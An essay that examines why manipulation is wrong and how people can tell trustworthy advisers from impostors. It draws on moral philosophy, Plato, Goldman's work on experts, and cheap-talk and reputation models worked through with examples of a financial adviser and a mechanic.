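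Hardly any philosopher thinks that manipulation is always wrong. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, an interrogator, Irving, may manipulate her to find it. On one view, this is still pro tanto wrong, which means that manipulation always counts against an act, but saving the city outweighs that. Irving should then use an honest method if one would work as well. On another view, the presumption against manipulation does not apply here, as it does not for a magician or a footballer who feints to the left, so Irving has no reason to prefer honesty. Marcia Baron thinks that each view is right about some cases.

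People object to manipulation even when it does its target good. When they argue about whether a government may steer its citizens towards healthier food, for example, proof that the citizens benefit does not end the argument. They would have no grounds to object if manipulation were wrong only because it harms people. Harm is still the most obvious explanation when manipulation is wrong. Iago ruins Othello, and the rival in Gorin's example makes a woman lose her sobriety and her promotion. According to the entry, few people, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because of harm, though most people would agree that harm makes it worse.

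### A friend's lie

The entry also describes a case in which manipulation helps someone carry out her own decision. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, but she is later tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. The entry doesn't specify how. Suppose that one evening, when she is about to go back, he tells her falsely that her partner has gone abroad for the week. She stays, and by the end of the week the temptation has passed.

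If only harm matters, Irving has probably done nothing wrong. His lie carried a risk, since Tonya might have discovered it and stopped trusting one of the few people on her side. But suppose she never finds out. If reminding her why she left would have kept her away just as surely, it still seems he should have done that instead. Someone who thinks harm is the only problem has to say it made no difference which he chose.

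An explanation based on autonomy does better at first. Irving's lie interfered with Tonya's decision that evening, which counts against it, but it also protected a more important decision that she had made freely, which may justify it. He should still have preferred the reminder, because it would have protected the earlier decision without interfering with the later one. This explanation will not satisfy people who think it wrong to reduce someone's autonomy now, even to increase it overall.

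In a 2005 article, Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with what makes manipulation wrong. Manipulators usually rely on their targets to choose, and Tonya did choose to put her coat back. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would refuse all manipulation, because she thinks it is a normal and often valuable part of life, especially of falling in love. *Autonomy and online manipulation* likewise argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. Defenders of autonomy can answer that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. This answer works for Othello, who wanted a faithful wife but killed her because he falsely believed she was unfaithful. It doesn't work for Tonya, because her false belief helped her do what she had resolved to do.

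Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) explains more exactly what Irving did to Tonya. On Renzo's view, a manipulator uses the target's ability to respond to reasons to make her respond badly, and she can respond badly even while doing the right thing, if she does it for the wrong reason. The danger gave Tonya an excellent reason to stay away, but she stayed away because she thought nobody would be home. Renzo argues that Irving is "still imposing" an end on her, that of achieving her goal, because he has not left her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

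The objection that he imposes an end on her has to rest on his method, because the end was already hers. If he had driven her to her sister's house at her request, he would also have wanted her to keep her resolution, but he would have imposed nothing. The objection would be much weaker if she had told him a month earlier to stop her by any means he liked, because she would then have chosen both the goal and the way of reaching it.

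Sophie Gibert thinks philosophers have misidentified what makes manipulation wrong. In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply to her, Parmer (2024) quotes her view that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the person has against interference. Making someone reason worse is not enough to make it wrong. In one of her examples, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters so that the sweaters seem cheap. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe until he starts taking foolish risks. Gibert thinks neither the saleswoman nor the player does anything wrong.

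Gibert would ask which right Irving infringed. She allows that people may have a right not to be misled, and if so, he infringed that one. If he had instead flattered Tonya into staying, it is much less clear that he would have infringed any right, and if he infringed none, he would not have wronged her. Parmer finds this ad hoc. Gibert has no general theory of these rights, and she would have to explain how misleading people can be wrong when manipulating them is not wrong as such. People also often complain that someone is being manipulative, and on Gibert's view that complaint is misplaced unless it is really about something else. Parmer denies that Gibert's examples are as innocent as Gibert thinks, and adds that conventions the participants accept can explain the examples from games and bargaining.

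Most of these theories can permit Irving to lie if Tonya is in serious danger and nothing honest would work. They differ on whether he has anything to answer for afterwards. If he wronged her, even justifiably, he probably owes her the truth once she is safe. In a footnote to his 1996 paper, Noggle considers cases where the only way to get a person into a better state of mind is to put her into a worse one first. He writes that manipulation always degrades its target, but not always decisively. How far it is excusable depends partly on how important the final state is and how bad the intermediate one is. A week of believing that a dangerous man is at large seems a minor harm, while a year of believing that nobody else could ever love her would be a serious one.

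### The surgeon's figures

Many nudges benefit the people they steer, and philosophers still disagree about which of them are manipulative. For example, a surgeon might quote the survival rate instead of the death rate to get patients to agree to an operation, when the operation is best for them.

Some defenders of nudging reply that he had to give at least one of the figures, and if he gave both, one had to come first, so it can't be manipulative to choose the order deliberately. The encyclopedia entry answers with a story about Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on an underground train so crowded that passengers are bound to bump into one another. Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse Jones for doing this.

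The surgeon will influence his patient however he presents the figures, but he can avoid choosing his words for that purpose. He might give every patient, including those he hopes will refuse, both figures in the same order. His wording would still have a small effect, but it would no longer push each patient towards whatever he recommended.

If the surgeon does choose the survival figure for its effect, the definitions differ on whether he is manipulating her. He puts no pressure on her. Susser and colleagues would probably call the influence manipulative if she could not easily notice it. On Noggle's 1996 account, the answer depends on what he thinks of her state of mind. If he thinks she is too frightened of dying to think of anything else, and he mentions survival to restore her sense of proportion, he is counselling her. If he thinks she is already weighing the risks sensibly and wants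 to sway her anyway, he is manipulating her. The account of manipulation as inducing mistakes is harder to apply. She would accept the operation after one description and refuse it after the other, and if she has no settled preference, it is not obvious which answer would be the mistake. Klenk would ask whether the surgeon cared if the figure helped her to see her reasons or would have used it regardless.

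None of these verdicts changes if the operation adds ten years to her life, but that benefit might justify manipulating her. Susser and colleagues say that the good done by a manipulative nudge may outweigh the harm it does to autonomy. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, warns that the harm can also outweigh the good, making a nudge undesirable even though it benefits its target. The degree of manipulation presumably matters too. *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024) measures it with a hypothetical disclosure test, which is related to the question of whether an influence would still work if it were explained.

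Giving more information does not completely remove the problem. According to the entry, even a nutrition label encourages shoppers to think about health more than taste. Still, instead of picking the most effective number, the surgeon can give both figures and ask his patient what worries her most. This takes only a few minutes, and he may learn that she is less afraid of dying than of being unable to look after her husband while she recovers, which neither figure covers.

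### The consequentialist's dissent

An adviser can therefore manipulate someone while serving her real interests. All the definitions above allow this, though Barnhill's allows it in fewer cases. On most explanations of why manipulation is wrong, the benefit may outweigh the wrong but doesn't remove it. So serving the audience's interests isn't enough to make persuasion good, and it may not always be necessary. A charity can honestly persuade people to give money to strangers without claiming that the donors will be better off. But someone who gives advice claims to speak for the hearer's good, so good advice does seem to require serving the hearer's interests.

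A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will say that this gives too much weight to method. Parmer describes a simple version of the view, on which the wrongness of manipulation depends entirely on the pleasures and pains it produces. On this version, Irving's lie was not wrong if it kept Tonya safe and had no bad effects. The consequentialist can easily explain why we still feel that he should have used an honest method. Lies often come out, liars often misjudge what is good for other people, and people who get used to manipulating their friends seldom do it only in emergencies. We are therefore better off if people dislike manipulation in general, and we should expect that dislike to persist in the rare case where it serves no purpose.

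*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that even people who care only about welfare have a reason to oppose manipulation. The reason, which is close to Mill's for distrusting interference, is that manipulation replaces a person's own choice with that of a less-informed outsider. On this reasoning, the surgeon should hesitate to steer a patient whose home he has never seen. But the reason weakens as the adviser's knowledge improves, and it would disappear if he really did know better.

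Parmer objects that this rules out the possibility that someone can treat us badly simply by manipulating us. The consequentialist will answer that this possibility is what is in dispute. Examples may not settle the matter, since each side can explain the other's reactions, but they show what each has to accept. Imagine that Maya's adviser has lied to her for twenty years, always to benefit her, and has always been right about what would. The consequentialist has to say that she could not have had a better adviser, at least if honesty would have served her no better. Most other people will feel that he has wronged her, but they have to explain how, when she is richer, safer and closer to her brother than she would have been without him. Maya herself could not take part in the argument, because to her he looks the same as an adviser who lies to her for the commission.

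## How can an audience tell a trustworthy adviser from one who only seems so?

### Glaucon's unjust man

In the second book of the *Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates to prove that justice is worth having for its own sake, and imagines two men as a test (360e–361d). One is perfectly unjust but has a perfect reputation for justice, because a skilled criminal doesn't get caught. If any of his crimes comes to light, he can talk his way out of it. The other is perfectly just, but everyone thinks he is a villain. Glaucon gives him this reputation because if people honoured him, nobody could tell whether he loved justice or the honours. The just man is eventually tortured and killed, while the unjust man holds office, marries into any family he likes and never lacks business partners.

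Glaucon wants to know whether the just man or the unjust man who seems just has the better life, but his story also describes a problem for their neighbours. The people who go into business with the unjust man have good reason to trust him, since everything they can observe about him is in his favour. If his disguise is perfect, being more careful won't help them.

Xenophon, another follower of Socrates, attributes a more optimistic view to him. In the *Memorabilia*, Socrates says that the shortest and surest way to seem good at something is to become good at it (2.6.39). He imagines a man who wants to pass for a good flute-player (1.7.2). The man can buy the right clothes and gather a crowd of admirers, but he must never agree to perform, because his first performance would expose him.

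This is true of flute-players because they have to perform, and their listeners can hear wrong notes straight away. Socrates adds that a sham general or ship's pilot also gets found out, but only after leading people to disaster (1.7.3). Maya's financial adviser is even harder to expose, since she may not know for decades whether his advice was good.

Flute-playing is also a skill, whereas Glaucon's unjust man fakes a motive. A bad player can't play well even once, but a dishonest man can behave honestly for years, and has good reason to until he gets a chance to steal something valuable. In the last book of the *Republic*, Socrates says that clever, unjust men are like runners who start fast and tire on the way back (613b–c), so people usually recognise them in the end. That may be true, but someone who trusts such a man can lose their savings before he is found out.

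### What the audience is looking for

Philosophers disagree about what sort of willingness trustworthiness requires in addition to competence, and so about what an audience should look for.

Annette Baier holds that a trustworthy adviser must have good will towards the person who relies on him. This explains why people feel betrayed when they learn that someone helped them only for gain. Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, gives the example of Charlie, who keeps John's secret only because John is rich and well connected. John can rely on Charlie, but would stop trusting him if he knew his motive. But people also trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them. We could stretch "good will" to cover honesty and conscientiousness, but the philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that this makes it "a meaningless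 catchall". Good will is also hard to observe, because someone like Charlie behaves just as a real friend would.

Russell Hardin's account gives the audience something easier to investigate. He says a trustworthy person has an interest of his own in looking after yours, typically because he wants the relationship to continue. Maya can ask how her adviser earns his money and whether he depends on clients coming back. An example Hardin himself takes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* shows the weakness of this account. An army officer and a merchant called Trifonov make money together with army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft paper that defends Jones's theory, argues that Trifonov was never responding to the officer's dependence on him, and that his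 interests led him to act for a while as if he were.

On Katherine Hawley's account, trustworthy people keep their commitments and avoid making ones they can't keep, whatever their motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague, but you have no right to feel betrayed if one day there are no leftovers. You might have that right if the two of you had agreed to share lunch.

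Charlie counts as trustworthy on this account because he keeps his promise. Kelsall defends this result by saying that John also trusts Charlie *as* a friend, and that friendship requires good motives but trust in general does not. A commitment is easier to check than a motive, particularly if it is in writing. But people can keep their commitments and still let others down. Andrew Kirton describes a sailor who felt betrayed when he nearly drowned because his rescuers kept to their duty to save the officers first, although the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. Maya might feel the same way if an adviser did exactly what his contract required while she ruined herself.

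On Jones's account, an adviser is trustworthy to Maya about her savings if he is competent with savings and would treat her counting on him as a compelling reason to act. He might do so out of affection or professional conscience. Fear would not be enough, because a frightened adviser is responding to a threat and would stop if the threat went away.

Trustworthiness is mostly wasted if nobody can detect it, so Jones also describes "rich trustworthiness". Alfano and Huijts quote her definition, which requires a person to be "willing and able reliably to signal" the areas in which others can count on her. Besides being honest, such a person has to know the limits of her own competence and what other people will take as a sign of it. Saying "trust me" won't work, because it gives people who don't already trust her no reason to start. If an adviser tells Maya that he understands pensions but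 that a lawyer should read the lease, he helps her see where to rely on him, although a dishonest adviser could say the same thing.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2013 talk that people who worry about falling trust should aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, rather than more trust overall. She mentions the fraudster Bernard Madoff, whose clients would have been better off trusting him less. So we should judge a cue by how well it separates good advisers from bad ones. A cue that made Maya trust both of her advisers more would only make it easier for the worse one to get her money.

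### Seeming able, honest and kind

In the *Rhetoric*, a handbook on persuasion from the fourth century BC, Aristotle divides trustworthiness into good sense, virtue and good will, which he says make speakers convincing apart from their arguments (1378a). He reaches this list by asking how advice goes wrong. A speaker may lack the sense to see what is best, or see it but not say it because he has a bad character. He may also be sensible and decent but not care enough about his hearers to recommend what he knows is best for them.

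Aristotle concludes that hearers will trust anyone who *seems* to have all three qualities. He also says this impression should come from the speech itself, not from what people already thought of the speaker (1356a). This helps a newcomer with no reputation, but it also means a speaker can create the impression just by choosing his words well.

An influential 1995 review of research on trust, by Roger Mayer and two colleagues, concluded that people look for ability, integrity and benevolence, which closely match Aristotle's good sense, virtue and good will. The review defined integrity as following principles the truster finds acceptable. So a manipulator who wants to seem to have integrity has to know his audience's principles, but he doesn't have to live by them.

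Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, argues that manipulators can fake all three, and can fool people who are looking for the right kinds of evidence. One main example is the American radio host Alex Jones, who said in 2015 that the US government had bombed its own troops with a weapon that turns people gay, and told new listeners to look it up. Those who did found reports in respectable newspapers that the Pentagon had once considered using such a weapon on enemy soldiers. The reports did not support his claim, but they were close enough to make him look well informed. The Flat Earth Society gives visitors calculations to check for themselves. These are meant to show that nobody could photograph Chicago from the Michigan shore if the earth were round, and the society then produces such a photograph. A visitor who works through the calculations may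 feel that she has confirmed the theory independently, although she has taken the crucial assumption on trust.

Manipulators can also exaggerate their credentials or say that credentials don't matter. To appear benevolent, they may tell followers that those who follow them are cleverer than other people, or that someone is fighting to protect them. Cults use an extreme form of this called love bombing, showering new recruits with attention and affection. To appear to have integrity, manipulators can announce political views that the audience shares and tell emotional stories about sacrifices they have made. People have good reason to be impressed by someone who makes a great personal sacrifice to do the right thing, but telling a story about it requires no sacrifice.

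Porter's cases show that such forgeries exist, but not how often they succeed. A slightly closer look would expose some of them. A listener who compared what Alex Jones said with what the newspapers reported would have noticed the difference, but most people checking a radio host stop once they find something similar. Catching him later may be harder because, as Porter points out, people who already trust a manipulator have a reason to doubt whoever corrects him.

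### Two experts who disagree

In the *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from a pretender (170d–e). Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a modern version of this question, in which two people who both claim to be experts disagree and a novice must decide which to believe. She has no opinion of her own on the subject, or none she has confidence in. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use. The table gives rough estimates of how hard each would be for an impostor to fake and how much of it she could check.

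| Evidence | Cost to an impostor | What a novice can check |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Low for a good speaker | Who answered whom, but rarely who was right |
| Agreement of other experts | Low for followers, high for independent experts | How many agree, but seldom why |
| Credentials | Low to exaggerate, high to earn | Whether they exist, if she trusts the issuer |
| Interests and biases | Low to conceal, high to give up | Fees and declared funding |
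| Track record | High where results are quick and plain | Results she can see for herself |

Novices can't usually judge an expert's arguments directly, because they don't know whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But Goldman thinks they can learn from watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a well-prepared debater will beat a genuine expert every time unless the expert is also good at debating. Goldman too is wary of quick, smooth answers. A debate could still help Maya, because the charming adviser hasn't read the lease and won't have much to say when the careful one brings up the rent clause. It might not expose an impostor who had read it.

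How much weight experts' agreement deserves depends on how they came to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert approves 80 per cent of sound investments and 20 per cent of unsound ones. Her approval then multiplies the odds that an investment is sound by 80/20 = 4. If Maya at first thought the odds were even, she should now be 80 per cent confident that it is sound. A second expert who is equally accurate and works independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, making them 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But suppose the second expert instead repeats the first one's verdict nine times out of ten, whether or not it is right. His agreement multiplies the odds by 90/90 = 1, so Maya should still be only 80 per cent confident, however many more experts like him agree.

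Goldman's general rule is that a second opinion Y adds support to a first opinion X about a hypothesis H only if

P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false).

The second expert's agreement can count for something even if he isn't completely independent of the first, since he might have looked for flaws in the first one's reasons and found none. Levy objects that novices can't tell whether this has happened. Scientists constantly rely on one another's results, and only an insider can tell when they rely on them too much. People who reject a scientific consensus often exploit this difficulty by calling the consensus groupthink.

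Credentials are a kind of agreement too, because a degree shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's knowledge. A good one is hard to earn, and Maya can look it up. This excludes many impostors, but in a long public dispute both sides can usually find someone with impressive qualifications. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of what two historians called the "merchants of doubt", people who promoted false doubts about scientific findings. A credential is also weak evidence of its holder's motives, since an adviser can pass an examination on pensions without caring what happens to Maya's.

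Evidence about an adviser's interests gives an audience some help. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader would want to know who paid for a study, although the difference doesn't prove that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Maya can ask about commissions, but an adviser may conceal one. She is less likely to notice a bias that everyone in the profession shares, such as a tendency to exaggerate how much people need financial advisers. Levy adds that each side in a dispute can accuse the other of having something to gain. Climate scientists need grants, for instance, and a novice may not know why grants are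 less corrupting than money from an oil company.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's answer when she gives it may be able to check it later, because a hard question can become easy. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, a driver who understands nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts after a mechanic has worked on it. And because there are thousands of medicines to choose from, a doctor who repeatedly picks one that works is probably not guessing. Once novices have identified a few experts in this way, they can give some credit to the people those experts trained or recommend.

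Judging an adviser by results works best for repairs. Levy observes that if your new brake pads work, you know your mechanic can fit them, but not whether you needed them. Much financial advice is similarly hard to judge this way, since Maya's savings may grow simply because the whole market rose.

Levy concludes that the five kinds of evidence let people extend trust they already have, but don't give them an independent basis for it. Someone who trusts universities will believe a professor, while someone who thinks universities are corrupt can check the same qualifications just as carefully and still not know whether to believe the professor. This seems right about the disputes that interest Levy most, such as those over climate change, where skilled people have worked hard to imitate expertise. But these are the cases that ordinary checks have failed to settle. Levy accepts that the checks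 catch some unreliable advisers, and nobody has made a similar effort to make Maya's adviser look credible. If she looks him up and finds that he has no licence and that three former clients are suing him, she has enough reason to choose someone else.

Alfano and Huijts suggest that trust can also be extended by vouching. If a friend recommends an adviser and accepts some of the blame if he turns out to be a bad one, Maya has two reasons to listen. People who are competent in a field tend to be better than average at recognising competence in it, and a friend who cares about her is unlikely to knowingly send her to a cheat. The first reason applies only if the friend knows something about money, since a friend who doesn't may have been won over by the adviser's charm.

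### Why cues stop working

A cue that costs a lot is not necessarily a good one. An expensive office costs an honest adviser and a cheat the same rent, so it tells Maya very little, unless honest advisers keep their clients for longer and have more years in which to recover the money. What matters is whether the cue costs a cheat more. Suppose that getting hired is worth B to an adviser, and that displaying a certain cue costs a trustworthy one c_T and an impostor c_I. If

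c_T < B < c_I,

the trustworthy adviser will display it and the impostor won't. An examination on pensions might take someone who already understands them 100 hours of work and someone who doesn't 1,000. But if B becomes large enough, the impostor will put in the 1,000 hours, or pay somebody to sit the examination for him.

Cues that separate the honest from the dishonest are harder to find than cues that separate the knowledgeable from the ignorant, because a clever cheat can usually say or do whatever an honest person would. The most promising cues expose the adviser to a loss if he is deceiving his client. O'Neill's example is a shop that makes itself vulnerable to her by letting her return socks, no questions asked. A shop that sold bad socks would soon lose money on that policy. A client can't get a refund on a badly planned retirement, but her adviser could turn down commissions, which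 would cost him more if he had been planning to live on them.

Cues that are easy to fake can still be informative as long as nobody is faking them. Suppose that half of all financial advisers are trustworthy, and that 60 per cent of these admit their doubts without being asked, compared with only 10 per cent of the others. If an adviser admits his doubts, the chance that he is trustworthy is 30/(30 + 5), or about 86 per cent. If a sales course then teaches the others to confess to a few doubts, and 60 per cent of them do, the chance falls to 30/(30 + 30), or 50 per cent, the same as for an adviser picked at random. Trustworthy advisers behave as they did before, but admitting doubt no longer distinguishes them. Until clients realise this, they will trust the imitators more than they should.

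Signs of trustworthiness are subject to Goodhart's law, roughly the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Goldman cites a similar warning from the legal scholar Scott Brewer that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay well for the right demeanour. Lawyers coach their witnesses, and the sophists sold similar coaching in Plato's time.

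Xenophon's advice therefore holds when the easiest way to produce a cue is to acquire the quality it stands for. For most people, learning the flute is the easiest way to sound like a good flute-player for an hour, but sounding like a caring adviser for an hour is much easier than caring about a client for thirty years. Some cues fall in between because they are hard to keep up. A cheat can remember Maya's brother's name at one meeting, but being consistently helpful about small matters that earn him nothing takes more effort. Formal models of reputation describe when an adviser will think such an effort worthwhile.

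### What an honest adviser leaves out

Most advisers avoid outright lies, partly because getting caught is so damaging. Some writers call this "shallow honesty", because an adviser can do this and still choose true statements for their effect. Maya's adviser could truthfully tell her that the restaurant is on a busy street and that her brother is an excellent cook, but never mention the rent. These writers contrast shallow honesty with "deep honesty", which means explaining what you actually believe, including things the listener would want to know but hasn't asked about, and letting the listener decide how to respond.

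A deeply honest adviser doesn't have to be blunt or say everything. He may refuse to discuss another client's affairs, for example, as long as he makes it clear that he is refusing. Maya can take what he says as a fair picture of what he thinks. If he were only shallowly honest, she could believe each sentence but would have to work out what he left out and why.

Deep honesty, which rules out misleading omissions as well as false statements, is worth more to a client but harder to recognise. She can check a false statement against the accounts, so a careful cheat avoids making one. An omission leaves her nothing to check until she learns the missing fact from somebody else.

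An adviser gives a client some evidence that he is trustworthy when he volunteers information that costs him money, for instance by telling her that an ordinary savings account would suit her nearly as well and that she wouldn't need to pay him to open it. But an adviser can fake this candor. The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes a waiter who would warn a large party off the dish they had ordered, recommend something slightly cheaper, and then find them very willing to take his advice about wine and dessert. A disclosure is better evidence when the adviser stands to lose more from it than he could hope to gain from the client's trust. Honest disclosures can also backfire, because a client who hears an adviser's doubts may decide that he doesn't know his job.

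Maya can test whether the adviser leaves things out if she knows an important fact and he doesn't know she knows it. Suppose her brother has already shown her the rent clause. She could give the adviser the lease without mentioning the clause and see whether he brings it up. She doesn't need financial expertise to judge the result. If he says nothing about it, he either hasn't read the lease carefully or has chosen not to tell her, and either is a reason to go elsewhere. If he mentions it, he has passed one test, though he may have had nothing to gain by staying silent.

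Maya can't keep setting traps for her adviser forever. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive having its roots inspected, even if they were healthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who asks a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car. That person is no longer trusting the friend. But Maya has only just met her adviser, so there isn't much trust to damage yet.

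## Why might an honest adviser mislead in order to look honest?

Suppose the lease turns out to be harmless, and Maya's adviser, who is honest and has researched the restaurant, thinks it is a good investment. But he knows that advisers who earn a commission also say "invest", and Maya can't tell whether he is one of them. If he says "don't", she will trust him more and listen to him next year when she makes decisions about her pension. So he may have a reason to give her bad advice now, even though he wants only what is good for her.

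In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) turned this idea into a mathematical model. His main example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If she says so, the policymaker she advises may suspect her of racism and discount her later advice. Morris was following Glenn Loury, who argued in 1994 that the people most faithful to a community's values are usually also the most anxious to stay in good standing there, so when someone says something that offends those values, listeners become more doubtful that he shares them.

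### A model of suspicion

This is a model of "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make. In Maya's case it works as follows.

1. The restaurant is either sound (state 1) or unsound (state 0), and each is equally likely.
2. The adviser sees a signal of the state, which is correct with probability g. Maya has no information of her own.
3. With probability L the adviser is good, meaning that he wants exactly what Maya wants. Otherwise he is biased, and always wants her to invest as much as possible because he earns a commission.
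4. He says "invest" (message 1) or "don't" (message 0), and she chooses an amount a between 0 and 1. Her loss is (a − state)², so she does best to set a equal to the probability that the restaurant is sound.
5. Maya finds out whether the restaurant was sound and revises her opinion of the adviser. She then brings him a new and unrelated decision, and they go through the same steps again.

L is the adviser's reputation. In the second period he no longer needs to protect it, so a good adviser reports his signal and a biased one says "invest". The better his reputation is by then, the more Maya will respond when he says "invest", and both kinds of adviser want her to respond. They therefore want a good reputation so that people will listen to them later, and Morris doesn't need to assume that they enjoy being well thought of.

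Suppose that g = 0.8 and L = 0.5, and that in the first period, too, the good adviser reports truthfully and the biased one always says "invest". (The biased adviser will do this unless the next decision matters to him more than about one and a half times as much as this one.) Only a good adviser with an unfavourable signal says "don't", so after hearing it Maya puts the probability that the restaurant is sound at 0.2. "Invest" could come from either kind of adviser, so it moves her less:

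P(sound | "invest") = (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6.

If she had been sure he was good, she would have gone to 0.8. Once she knows how the restaurant turned out, she also revises her opinion of him.

| Advice | Restaurant | New probability that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| "Invest" | Sound | 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44 |
| "Invest" | Unsound | 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17 |
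| "Don't" | Sound or unsound | 1 |

An adviser who says "Invest" loses reputation even when he is right, because a biased adviser recommends every restaurant, while a good one misses a fifth of the sound ones. Since a biased adviser never says "Don't", saying it gives an adviser a perfect reputation even when he is wrong. An adviser who talks Maya out of a sound investment therefore has a better reputation afterward than one who correctly tells her to make it.

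This does not depend on the numbers. Morris proves that in every equilibrium where the first-period advice carries any information, "invest" lowers the adviser's reputation and "don't" raises it, however the restaurant turns out. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

### When the good adviser gives in

A good adviser with an unfavourable signal has no dilemma, since saying "don't" is both truthful and good for his reputation. If the signal is favourable, he has to weigh the harm a lie would do to Maya now against the benefit to both of them later.

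If he tells the truth, she invests 0.6, and her expected loss is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20. If he says "don't", she invests 0.2, and her expected loss is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.52. The lie therefore raises her expected loss in the first period by 0.32. In the second period, her expected loss is 0.160 if he has a perfect reputation and about 0.186 if he has the reputation that honesty would leave him with on average. The lie therefore lowers her second-period loss by only about 0.026, because she learns something even from an adviser she distrusts. He will lie only if the second decision matters more than about 12.4 times as much as the first.

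Few of Maya's later decisions will matter twelve times as much as her retirement savings, so a good adviser who cares only about her will probably be frank about the restaurant. Morris similarly says that information is certain to be lost only when the present decision is relatively unimportant. But his results for the first period hold whatever the adviser's reason for wanting a good reputation. An adviser who hopes that Maya's whole family will hire him for decades could easily value his reputation enough to pass the threshold.

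Once good advisers start to shade their advice, they have less reason to be candid. Suppose Maya comes to expect that a good adviser will hide half of his favourable signals. She then takes "don't" less seriously, so it lowers her probability only to 0.4, while "invest" raises it to 0.56. Her loss from a lie falls from about 0.32 to about 0.10. Saying "invest" also hurts the adviser's reputation more than before, cutting it to about 0.29 even if the restaurant proves sound.

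If good advisers always said "don't", Maya would learn nothing about the restaurant from hearing it. She would learn nothing about the restaurant from "invest" either, since only biased advisers would say it, and they would say it of any restaurant. A biased adviser who said "invest" would lose his reputation without persuading her, so he would say "don't" as well. Maya would then hear the same advice from everybody and learn nothing about restaurants or advisers. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. In every cheap-talk game, one possible outcome is that everyone ignores the talk. Morris proves that this is the only possible outcome if the future matters enough compared with the present.

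The harder good advisers try to distinguish themselves from biased ones, the less they can. Greater eagerness to stand out can help honest people when a sign of trustworthiness is harder for an impostor to produce, as a pass in a difficult examination is. But a biased adviser who says "don't" gives up only the influence he would have had by saying "invest", and that influence shrinks as good advisers become more cautious. A longer relationship doesn't necessarily help either. An adviser who always told the truth would eventually earn a good name, but a patient one loses little by lying early to earn it sooner.

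### What Maya gains by judging him

Morris identifies three effects that arise when Maya judges her adviser by his past advice. The discipline effect is that a biased adviser may sometimes give her an honest "don't" to protect his reputation. In one of Morris's examples, a biased adviser cares ten times as much about the second decision as about the first. He lies most of the time when his reputation is very good or very bad, because one more piece of advice will hardly change it. When his reputation is in between, he is more willing to give honest advice to improve it. The sorting effect is that Maya learns something about which kind of adviser she has, and this helps her weigh his advice the second time. The political correctness effect is the loss of a good adviser's candour.

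If the good adviser would tell the truth anyway, the decision-maker benefits from discipline and sorting without losing any candour. If he cares so much about his reputation that his advice becomes uninformative, she loses his candour and gains neither discipline nor sorting, because biased and good advisers now sound the same. Between these extremes, any of the three effects can outweigh the others. Where the loss of candour is largest, she would be better off if her adviser knew that someone who had never heard of him would make the next decision.

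### The honest mechanic

In Morris's model, Maya can still make up her own mind if the advice is useless. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki 2003), an expert's concern to look good can leave him with no customers. The expert is a mechanic who serves a series of motorists, each of whom needs him once. A car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A motorist gains u from the right repair, loses a larger amount, w, from the wrong one, and gets nothing if she stays at home. The mechanic is almost certainly honest, in which case he shares his customers' gains and losses, but there is a small chance that he is a crook who replaces every engine. Motorists can see his past repairs but not which repairs were needed.

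Suppose that u = 1, w = 2, and the chance that a mechanic is a crook is 1 per cent. An honest mechanic who does his job properly replaces half of the engines he sees and a crook replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. If his first seven jobs are all engine replacements, the probability that he is a crook rises to 56 per cent, and an eighth raises it to 72 per cent. Motorists stay at home once the probability passes two-thirds, so he would lose his customers after the eighth.

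Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines and finds that the next car needs one too. If he replaces it, he gains 1 and never works again. If he does a tune-up instead, he and the motorist each lose 2, but he proves that he is honest, since a crook never does tune-ups, and he can expect to gain 1 from every later customer. The lie leaves him 3 worse off today. According to Wolitzky's lecture slides *Reputation in Markets* (2024), he will prefer the lie if δ, the value of a gain next time relative to the same gain now, is greater than (u + w)/(2u + w). With u = 1 and w = 2, the threshold is 3/4.

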